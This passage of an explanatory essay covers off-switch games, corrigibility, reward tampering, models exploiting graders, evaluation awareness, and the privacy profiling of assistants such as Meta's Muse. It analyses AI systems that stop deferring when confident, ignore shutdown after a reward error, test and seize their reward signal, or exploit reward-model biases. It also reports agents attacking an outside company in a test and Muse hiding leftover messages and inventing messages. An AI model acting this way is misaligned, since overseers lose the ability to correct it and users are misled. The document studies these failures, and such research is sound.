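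incentive = expected value if the human decides − the larger of E[*U*] and 0

Here E[*U*] is the expected value of acting without permission. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting without permission is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A perfect judge would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The incentive to defer is the difference, 6 − 2 = 4.

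This is another example of the value of information. The robot can learn whether the action is good from the human's decision, before the action can do any harm. It has no such reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, because it would learn nothing about *U* from a lightning strike.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot's beliefs allow that the action could turn out either good or bad. But the incentive to defer shrinks as the robot's uncertainty does. Suppose its belief about *U* is a bell curve with an average of 2. Deferring to a perfectly rational human then adds about 3.1 if the standard deviation is 10, but less than 0.01 if it is 1.

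### An overseer who makes mistakes

Real overseers sometimes allow bad actions and stop good ones. Suppose the judge errs 5% of the time in either direction:

| Chance that the action is good | Act without permission | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

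At 0.99, the system does better by its own calculation if it stops deferring. With these payoffs, deferring is better than acting only when the chance that the action is bad exceeds the judge's error rate. To follow this rule, a system must estimate how often its overseer is wrong, which is itself a guess about a person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by modelling a noisy-rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. The robot defers if it is uncertain enough about an action's real value and if the human's permission depends strongly enough on that value. Their example of an overseer who fails the second condition is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch.

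In the paper's simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was easier to correct but less useful, so making the system as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. The robot lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that other sources could weaken the robot's incentive to defer.

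### Should a confident system stop deferring?

On one view, the last row of the table describes good behaviour. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence about what the person wants. It proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot serves her better by sometimes disobeying. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

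The opposing view is that people need an off switch most when the system's confidence is misplaced. Suppose the system estimates a 0.99 chance that an action is good, but because of a flaw in its reasoning, the true chance is 0.60. It acts because it expects acting to be worth 0.4 more than deferring. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.5, so people lose 3.5. If more than about 10% of the system's very confident judgements are wrong in this way, people would be better off with a system that always deferred.

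Higher stakes lower that figure sharply. If a bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −10, the system would have to be about 99.99% sure to expect a gain of 0.4 from acting. If the true chance were again 0.60, acting would leave people about 380 worse off than deferring would, so one such mistake in a thousand confident judgements would cancel the gains.

The two views are compatible, because Milli and colleagues' proof assumes that the robot has a correct model. When they studied incorrect models, they found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about, because her order may look wrong under every reward function the robot can consider. A robot whose model includes extra, irrelevant features obeys more. They recommend that designers favour obedience while models of people remain unreliable, which seems right for any action that people can't easily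 undo.

### When each side knows something different

An overseer may judge perfectly and still lack information that the system has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether its code is for the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

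| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, the user does best to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. If the assistant runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore includes acting without permission, even though the user is perfectly rational.

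If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could approve exactly the matching cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without any loss. But they also found that allowing limited communication can make the assistant defer less, as can giving the human more information or the assistant less. A designer who wants a system to ask permission should therefore have it explain what it knows as fully as possible, and should check whether partial measures help.

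### A faulty model can ignore correction

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's probabilities as a subjective belief, and nothing in the game ensures that the belief is accurate. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example of what a single programming error can do. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always takes that action.

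This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which outweighs anything the human can gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the system learns from the instruction only through its faulty reward function, under which shutting down still looks worse. If designers instead program the system to obey shutdown instructions whatever it believes, the human can get 0.9 on average. Carey also gives cases in which this override isn't enough, because the rest of the system still has a reason to avoid it.

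An off switch that relies on a system's uncertainty works only if the system's probabilities and its account of possible human goals are sound. Carey would rather depend on one small component that engineers can verify. The two approaches can support each other, since a system that treats shutdown as useful information has less reason to resist a separate override.

Even without a programming error, a wrong starting belief can make a system impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot and a person building a shape from blocks. The person wants shape A, which needs the next block at the side. The robot thinks shape B more likely, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. It assumes that the person acts as if alone. If she puts a block at the side, the robot reasons that she would certainly do this for A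 and would do it half the time for B. With a starting probability *b* for A, the new probability is:

2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*)

If *b* is 0.3, this comes to 0.46, so the robot still builds B. Putting a block on top would only strengthen its wrong guess. Whenever *b* is below one-third, no move would get her the shape she wants.

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is to have the robot assume that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants A. They proved that, in a particular class of games, this assumption lets the robot identify the person's goal in one step. Other researchers have objected that such a robot is more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people and would misread someone who wanted B but put the first block wherever was convenient. Lazarski and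 Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more strongly to what the person does, which gives her more control.

### Assistance games in practice

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational, but most later work still used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Minecraft in which the assistant watches a person build a house and helps without seeing the plan. The goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

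An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually places blocks wrongly at first. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to search ahead. With a simulated person, it built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from about 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3% and saved the person only a few actions.

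Real participants rated three helpers on a five-point scale:

| Helper | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones. The system treated interference as information about the goal, as in the off-switch result, but in practice. However, misplaced blocks do little harm, and the study didn't test whether the system would accept being shut down.

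The choice model mattered here too. Models that maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated people's actions predicted them well but built too slowly. Training with a model that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants.

Language-model assistants can use the same framework. The question-asking method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues is an assistance game in which messages are moves. It satisfied more of its simulated users' preferences than a specially trained competing method. Users can also set their own penalties for questions and wrong actions, so the designer doesn't have to fix one penalty for everyone.

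*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for a person and an assistant who play many rounds. The pair's average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also shows that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee has two demanding conditions. The human must also follow a learning algorithm, and her preferences may change over time but not in response to the interaction. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant that influences what its user wants.

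### What the reward refers to

In an assistance game, the designer specifies that the reward belongs to the person. Many other systems have to work out their goal from a reward signal, a number that arrives through a sensor or a computer. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced system can't tell from past data what such a number refers to.

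They imagine a box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the system as its reward. The system can form two accounts of its goal: a world account, in which it should improve the state of the world that the box measures, and a signal account, in which it should raise the number it receives. Past data fit both accounts equally well because the number has always matched the state of the world. The calendar assistant faces the same ambiguity if its user rates it every Friday, since its goal could be a good week for her or a high rating.

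More data of the same kind can't separate the accounts. They make different predictions only when the signal and the world come apart, so a system that plans ahead may have a reason to bring such a case about. That would be a test action aimed at its overseers' signal. Suppose the system earns 0.8 per round by doing its job and would earn 1 per round by controlling the signal, if the signal is what counts. If it isn't, the test wastes one round. With *n* rounds left, the test is worthwhile if the probability of the signal account is above 4 ÷ (*n* + 4):

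| Rounds left | Probability needed to justify the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

A system with a long future would therefore run the test even if it thought the signal account very unlikely. If the result favoured that account, the system would have a reason to intervene in the signal permanently, after which it could no longer learn anything from the signal about what people want. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced system of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

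### The assumptions behind the argument

Cohen and colleagues' argument relies on six assumptions:

- The system is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and plans accordingly.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the account of the goal that its designers intended.
- Testing which account is right costs it little.
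- With enough possible actions, it can probably intervene in the signal, unless there is a theoretical reason why this is impossible.
- It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The calculation shows how much the third and fourth assumptions matter. With 1,000 rounds left, the system would leave the signal alone if it thought the signal account was less than 0.4% likely. But if people switched the system off after a failed test, it would lose the 800 points it could still have earned, so the test would be worthwhile only if the signal account was at least 80% likely. Oversight that reliably detects such tests could therefore weaken the argument considerably, at least until the system became capable enough to make the last two assumptions true.

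The paper discusses several remedies, including inverse reinforcement learning and myopia, and raises concerns about each. Myopia means giving the system a short planning horizon, and the first row of the table shows why that helps. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes that a system judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing that function later. This protects the function, but the system could still be wrong about what the function's inputs refer to.

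The list's weakest assumption may be that the system chooses its actions to obtain reward. Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) disputes this. In much of reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model. The model may never represent that number or aim for it. An assistant rewarded for sensible bookings might simply become disposed to make them. It would then have neither two accounts of its reward to compare nor a reason to test them.

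Critics often add an analogy with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care about food, friends and music. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with the paper's lead author, discusses both the objection and the analogy.

Turner's objection shows that training on reward need not produce a system that pursues reward, but it still could. The premise fits some designs better than others. A system that predicts its future reward and searches for actions that increase it is close to the one Cohen and colleagues describe. A language model can also learn from its training text how developers grade models, which gives it the concept of a grader even if it has no goal involving one yet.

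An assistance game weakens the argument because it specifies in advance whose reward counts, but training can make this ambiguous again. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in assistance games where a second language model is given the user's real task and judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user. But it would still be trained on the judge's verdict, so it could learn to get a favorable verdict without completing the task.

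### Models that reason about their graders

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit reward models, the programs that score its replies during training. They gave the language model documents describing invented biases of these reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It then also exploited biases it had only read about.

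A list of memorised habits can't explain that result. The model had combined a general tendency to do what graders supposedly favour with separate information about what they favoured. This combination makes a system's model of its overseers risky, because new information about a grader can change the system's behaviour without further training. But the researchers had put the tendency there, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it. The model may also have been acting out the behaviour in the documents without aiming for a high score.

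Other researchers study whether models recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. It looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates evaluations from natural conversations, and uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether the model says it is being tested. It also strengthens or weakens that direction to steer the model. Using both measures matters because a reviewer who read only the replies would miss any test that the model registered internally but didn't mention. But test questions also differ from conversation in style and subject, so a direction that separates the two may not represent the idea of being tested.

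In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents that attacked an outside company during a test seemed to be driven mainly by interest in how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*).

A model's interest in its grader doesn't identify its motive. A student may study a marking scheme to learn what the examiner considers a good answer, or to get marks without learning the subject. Likewise, a model might reason about a grader because it aims for the grader's approval, or because the grading is a clue to what the task requires. An investigator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly the evidence favors one explanation over the other. Suppose the investigator gives the approval explanation a prior probability of 0.10, and expects a model to mention its grader with probability 0.9 under that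 explanation and 0.6 under the other. If the model mentions its grader, the probability of the approval explanation rises only to 0.14.

A better test would use a case where approval and the real task conflict. Suppose the investigator tells the model that its grader favours a feature that would make the answer worse for the user. If a model that aims for approval would add the feature 80% of the time and one that aims to do the task would add it 10% of the time, seeing the model add it raises the probability that it aims for approval from 0.14 to 0.57. The investigator would still need further trials, including some in which the grader supposedly dislikes the same feature. If the model adds the feature only when it expects approval, it is responding to its beliefs about the grader. This still wouldn't show that the model has a lasting goal of its own, since it might be treating the grader's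 supposed preference as an instruction.

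## What inferred preferences reveal about people

An assistant usually has far more information about its users than about its graders. The calendar assistant, for example, put a probability of 0.39 on its user avoiding a colleague. If the guess is right, the assistant has learned something she may have wanted to keep private. If it is wrong, the guess can stay in her profile for years and affect how the assistant treats her, and she has no reason to look for it.

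### Conclusions that nobody supplied

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system remembers from what it infers. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to help her write to her manager to request sick leave. The system may remember the request. It may also infer her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health, none of which she typed. It bases these inferences on what it has learned about workplaces in general.

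Collecting less data therefore protects people only partly, because weak clues add up. Suppose 1% of users have a certain illness, and each of five messages contains a clue that is three times as likely to come from someone who has it. If the clues are independent, the first raises the probability from 1% to 3%, the third brings it to 21% and the fifth to 71%. A filter that checks the messages one at a time may find nothing medical in any of them. If the clues instead share an innocent cause, such as a sick parent, a system that treats them as independent will assign a healthy person the same 71% probability of having the illness.

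Monteiro and colleagues cite research in which users struggled both to predict what a language model could infer from their text and to reword it to prevent those inferences.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which the general user model's audit module applied, explains why a true conclusion from lawfully obtained data can still wrong someone. The theory describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared, such as "in confidence". All five have to fit the norms of the setting. A doctor can tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but telling the patient's employer would be a breach, even though the information is the same and other people already know it.

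Here is the theory applied to the guess that the calendar user avoids her colleague:

| What happens | Does it fit the setting? |
|---|---|
| She lets the assistant see her meetings | Yes, since it needs them to do its job |
| The assistant uses the guess once, to suggest an afternoon slot | Probably, since this serves the purpose she gave it the data for |
| The assistant stores the guess where her employer can read it | No, since she would expect to decide for herself whether to raise this at work |
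| The assistant's maker passes the guess to an advertiser | No, since this has nothing to do with scheduling |

Inference complicates the theory because she never sent the inferred information, so she had no chance to set terms for it. A company might argue that the conclusion is its own work, but it seems more reasonable that the terms on which she shared her calendar also cover whatever the system concludes from it and keeps. Nobody would accuse a human secretary of a breach for noticing three refusals, but the secretary's impression fades and stays in one person's memory, while a profile entry is searchable and easy to copy.

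The theory helps less in settings that have no settled norms yet, and most personal AI agents work in such settings. The assistant also draws inferences about the colleague, who has shared nothing with it.

### How accurately language models guess

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested language models on 520 real Reddit profiles. People first labelled the profiles with attributes such as location, age, income and occupation, and the models then tried to infer these from the comments. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. In one example, a comment about waiting for a "hook turn" points to Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. Anonymising the comments with a tool did not reliably prevent correct guesses.

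The labels came from people who had read the profiles, so the test covered attributes that a patient human could also work out. But Staab and colleagues estimate that the model did this at about a hundredth of a human's cost and in less than a two-hundredth of the time. Someone who would never have paid an investigator to study a stranger's comments could now have a program study the comments of thousands.

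Those figures are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4 and assistants can now read private conversations as well as public comments. In the 2026 study by Monteiro and colleagues, people rated 77.2% of the inferences from their own ChatGPT histories as accurate, close to the 76% and 79% that Shaikh and colleagues found for general user models. These ratings aren't comparable with the Reddit test results, because a guess about someone's city is either right or wrong, while a proposition such as "may feel work pressure while sick" is easy to agree with, and people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves.

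Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a system infers rare and sensitive traits. A service might have 4 million users, 1% of whom have a certain condition. If it flags 90% of those people and 5% of everyone else, it will store 36,000 true claims and 198,000 false ones, so only about 15% of the people it flags have the condition. The service could still report that it classifies about 95% of its users correctly.

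### What ChatGPT users thought of the guesses

Monteiro and colleagues studied how people feel about such inferences when they see them. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54, and built a tool that adapts the general user model to exported chats. The tool links each inference to the messages behind it and sorts the inferences into identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. It also scores each one's sensitivity based on the type of information, the social setting, people's expectations and the possible harm.

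In the paper's illustration, the system infers that a user "may feel work pressure while sick" from a request to edit a sick-leave note and a promise to finish some client work that night. It gives this inference a confidence of 78% and a sensitivity of 84%.

Each participant browsed the results and picked one inference that stood out in each category. The tool then added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category. One inference was missing, which left 215 for participants to rate.

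Most people were more curious than upset. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and one participant compared the tool to a journal that showed him patterns he had missed in his own logs. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort depended on whether the inference felt intrusive and also on whether it came as a surprise:

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Average comfort |
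|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One woman didn't dispute the tool's suggestion that she might be socially isolated, but she was disturbed that it could infer this from what she had written. The table also suggests that a company could make people more comfortable by getting them used to intrusive inferences. This is an unattractive option, since it would improve the ratings without making any inference less intrusive.

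Participants objected to true inferences as well as false ones. They saw no value in the system having 23 of the 166 accurate inferences. One agreed that the tool had described her planning habits correctly but couldn't see what use ChatGPT would have for the information. Another used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Fifteen accurate inferences made participants uncomfortable, including one about legal records that touched on gender identity, which the participant considered risky in the current political climate.

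Another 22 were inaccurate and uncomfortable. The tool had mistaken a detail in a pasted job advertisement for a fact about the applicant, attached somebody else's name to a user, and treated a single request as a lasting habit. People paste in other people's documents, do class assignments and share accounts. A system that assumes every prompt describes the user will therefore base part of its profile on material that isn't about them.

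### Who may use a guess, and what people wanted to control

Participants then rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference. The table gives average comfort out of 5:

| Use | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

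Participants had chosen to deal with ChatGPT's maker, and several saw advertisers as outsiders to that relationship. Some feared that advertisers would exploit their vulnerabilities, such as a health problem or trouble managing time. Because each question paired one recipient with one purpose, we can't tell from the ratings whether participants objected to the recipient or the purpose. About half the participants also found the idea of an outside tool that acts for them too abstract to judge separately from advertising.

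Participants wanted different controls depending on what was wrong with an inference. They wanted to correct false inferences, but were often willing to let true ones exist if nobody else could use them. They wanted inferences that mattered only for one task to expire with it, and they didn't want one mention of a subject to become a core fact about them. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that users need to see the messages behind each inference, accept or reject it before the system relies on it, and approve each outside recipient and purpose. They concede that this could become a burden, as answering direct questions about preferences can.

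The findings also support a case for inference. Participants tended to be more comfortable with inferences that were more useful (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match), and one said she could put up with feeling "a little creeped out" if it saved her time. Accurate inferences also tended to be useful, so removing false ones would improve both privacy and the quality of help. But with the fifteen inferences that were accurate and unwelcome, a user may have to choose between better help and more privacy.

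The study had only 18 participants, mostly young and at ease with AI, so it can't establish how common these reactions are. Half the inferences were chosen because they stood out and most of the rest because they were sensitive, so the percentages don't describe a whole profile. The tool also doesn't show what ChatGPT itself infers. Participants were reacting to a research tool that kept the results inside the session, which is less unsettling than finding the same sentences in a company's files.

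### What Meta's Muse records

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, does this on a commercial scale. It runs on a separate virtual machine for each user in Meta's cloud and can connect to email, messages and other services. According to TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), it had 4 million users in early October. TIME analysed the agent's internal instructions, which users can read through Muse's file browser.

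Meta instructs Muse to make hourly updates to its pages on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages cover how the user met each person, what they have in common, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" in the group. Every night, Muse analyses the day's conversations. Meta also directs it to infer goals that users "have not said out loud".

Goals of this kind are the ones a helpful assistant most needs to know and a user can least easily check. Someone who has been reading about divorce law may be planning to leave her husband, helping a friend or writing a novel. If Muse assumes the first and starts suggesting flats, it is acting on the most sensitive of the three explanations, and her husband may see the suggestions in a notification.

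One example in the instructions reads: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Such a note records what influences a person, which can differ from what she wants. A short message at ten could get the woman who opens a video app at eleven to go to bed or to stay on her phone, and the note would be equally useful for either. Gorman and Armstrong's simulated video service shows the danger of giving such knowledge to a system that maximises engagement. The example doesn't show that Muse maximises engagement, or that its nudges work against anyone's interests.

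Muse's instructions also describe agents on many virtual machines that "teach each other through shared lessons", after removing names and other identifying details. TIME gives the timing of persuasive nudges as an example. Removing those details protects the person the lesson came from, but not the next user, on whom the lesson may work just as well. Lessons pooled from millions of users could also show which nudges work on each type of person, which a test on one user rarely can.

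Meta has designed Muse to seem like a companion. Its instructions tell it to strengthen its relationship with the user and to notice inside jokes. In voice mode, it must never call itself "AI". People probably confide more in something that feels like a friend, and whatever they confide adds to the information available for the hourly update.

### What "forget" deletes

Users can tell Muse to forget something it has learned, but the message in which they first mentioned it may still be visible in the chat. TIME found an instruction for Muse not to point this out.

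Leftover messages matter more when a user deletes an inference than when she deletes a stored fact. If she deletes "is looking for a new job" but the messages that suggested it remain, a system that rereads them can draw the same conclusion again, unless it also records that she rejected it. A lesson that Muse has already shared without her name is even harder to withdraw, because removing her identity also removes the link needed to find and delete it. If her friends use Muse, their agents may also hold pages about her that her deletion request doesn't cover.

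### Meta's answer

Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to people, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be a helpful assistant. The company said that each person decides how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget specific things. It also said that it removes identifying details from the shared lessons before using them to improve the product overall, and that information doesn't pass directly from one virtual machine to another. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs wrote that the company wants users to be able to see the files Muse writes about how to serve them.

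In its launch announcement, Meta also promised that:

- no other user's agent can reach a person's virtual machine;
- a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet;
- Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and keeps a full record of what it has done;
- conversations and data in the virtual machine don't go to Meta's advertising systems;
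- users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models;
- a later version will encrypt everything with a key that only the user holds.

These are substantial protections, and the readable files are better than what most companies offer. A user who knows about the files can find and correct a false claim, the control that people in the ChatGPT study most wanted for false inferences. But TIME doubts that most users know the files exist.

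Several of the promises also have limits. Meta can use people's queries by default, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so anyone who never changes the setting has agreed by inaction. The retirement figures showed how many people leave a default alone. Arab48's *ميوز" من "ميتا" ينشئ ملفات تفصيلية عن أفراد العائلة والأصدقاء والزملاء* (2026) reports from Meta's help pages that company policy restricts staff access to the data, but no technical barrier prevents it when Meta needs access to run or secure the service. Meta also acknowledges on those pages that what Muse does on outside websites may indirectly affect the advertisements a person sees. If Muse visits a pharmacy's website for someone, the pharmacy may tell an advertising network about the visit, even though Meta never shared the conversation.

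Meta's best argument is that an assistant without such knowledge would be of little use. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* reports two of the company's examples: recognising that the sender of an invoice is the plumber who worked on the user's bathroom, and remembering which flowers her spouse likes. An assistant that knew neither would need the user to explain her life repeatedly. Meta's launch announcement adds that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations, which the friends would probably appreciate.

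None of those examples requires a record of tensions and alliances, though, or an estimate of how close two people are, so a company's reasons for remembering the plumber don't justify keeping the rest of the page.

### People who never signed up

The rest of the page is known from Muse's instructions, which Karan Joshi, an independent researcher, got by asking the agent for its own files and then shared with WIRED. Tom's Guide's summary of WIRED's report describes an hourly process that creates "a page for every person in the user's life". The pages have sections for facts, history, the relationship, shared interests, unfinished matters and ways to strengthen the relationship. According to Vesti.bg's *Скандал с AI асистента на Meta*, they can also cover past conflicts, how close the two people are and gift ideas.

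Muse's instructions sensibly require it to rely on evidence and to treat an invented detail as worse than a gap. The Tom's Guide writer, who had connected few services, asked her own Muse what information it had. Its answer included her job, where she lived and the fact that her three children played soccer, but no names for anyone outside the household. The instructions therefore show what Muse can build for a user who gives it a lot of access, while her results show that many pages may be nearly empty.

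Meta told reporters that Muse gathers information only from public sources and from what users choose to share. This is a fair description from the user's side, but what users share can include other people's information. If a man writes to his sister about his debts and she has connected her email, she has chosen to share information about him. In terms of contextual integrity, he wrote to her on the understanding that she would keep it to herself, and her agent is a new recipient that he may not know exists.

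The better objection to Muse keeping pages about a user's contacts is that it makes inferences about them. People have always told friends about other friends, and nobody needs a contact's consent to write his birthday in a diary. But Muse also rereads every message each hour and works out who is falling out with whom. If ten of the man's friends use Muse, there could be ten pages about him, each based on a different part of his life and each with its own mistakes. He can't read or correct them, and if one friend deletes a page at his request, the other nine remain.

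Tom's Guide notes that there is no evidence that Meta combines such pages into one profile for each non-user, and the planned encryption would help prevent that. It would also prevent Meta from looking up or correcting what a user's agent had written about someone else, so that person would depend entirely on the user's goodwill.

### Leaks, guesses and inventions

Within weeks of the launch, people began to find that Muse had information they hadn't meant to share. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* describes how Muse suggested an article to Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, based on a private text conversation. Muse's explanation was that it had read only incoming notifications. Aten then found that Muse was copying his message database and had reached row 187,462, although he said he had never given it full access to his disk.

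The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* describes a November Reuters review of more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. Muse had reminded one employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she didn't recall connecting to Muse. Tests with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, reproduced this access on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. When asked to read Signal messages, Muse used general permissions granted during setup, such as access to notifications. An iPhone blocked the same request.

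Another employee, who used Muse for fishing weather, received a message listing balances of $2,722.58 and $5,899.57 at two banks. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that he was seeing someone else's accounts. Meta called the cases isolated and said that Muse can reach other apps only with users' permission. It also said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, details the model had made up, and that Meta had already fixed them. Reuters couldn't establish which explanation was right.

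Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026) reports that a member of the Muse team wrote internally that the agent seemed to invent messages because its instructions pushed it to contact users between sessions. The team member added that the invented messages were often about uncomfortable subjects such as money and safety. If so, those instructions led the agent to make false claims despite the rule against made-up details.

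The person who gets such a message can't easily tell whether the system read the information somewhere, inferred it, invented it or mixed up two accounts. She should withdraw a permission if the system read it, correct her profile if the system inferred or invented it, and report a security breach if the system mixed up two accounts. A link from every claim to its source would usually let her tell these cases apart, which is another reason for the evidence trail that Monteiro and colleagues recommend.

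Apple responded by restricting how developers can use its accessibility tools on Macs and adding permissions designed for agents. The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that when Muse reached the United Kingdom in November, Meta changed its consumer terms after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority. It also reports that Meta agreed to report voluntarily to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

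### Profiling and sensitive inferences in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, interests, behaviour and personal preferences. The calendar assistant does this on a small scale when it forms its three hypotheses. The GDPR allows profiling, but whoever is responsible needs a legal basis, must keep personal data accurate and must generally let people see and correct it. With some exceptions, people also have a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. This right would apply to a loan refusal, but not to moving a meeting.

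The rules are stricter for special categories of data, such as health, sexual orientation and political opinions. Processing them is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that the stricter rules also cover data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction. Lithuania required certain officials to declare their private interests and published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner, which can reveal the official's sexual orientation.

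In C-21/23, a 2024 case about online pharmacies, the Court applied similar reasoning to orders for medicines. It accepted that the orders were health data even though it was only probable that the buyers would take the medicines themselves.

The calendar assistant gave a medical appointment a probability of 0.06, and neither judgment sets a probability above which a guess becomes health data. A broad reading protects people where they are most vulnerable, because a company can't escape the rules by deducing an illness instead of asking about it. Critics can reply that a capable enough model can infer something sensitive from nearly any calendar or shopping list, so the broad reading would place most personal data in the strictest category. Both points are sound, and better models make the conflict worse. A workable compromise might require a company to get explicit consent once its system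 records a claim about someone's health or acts on one.

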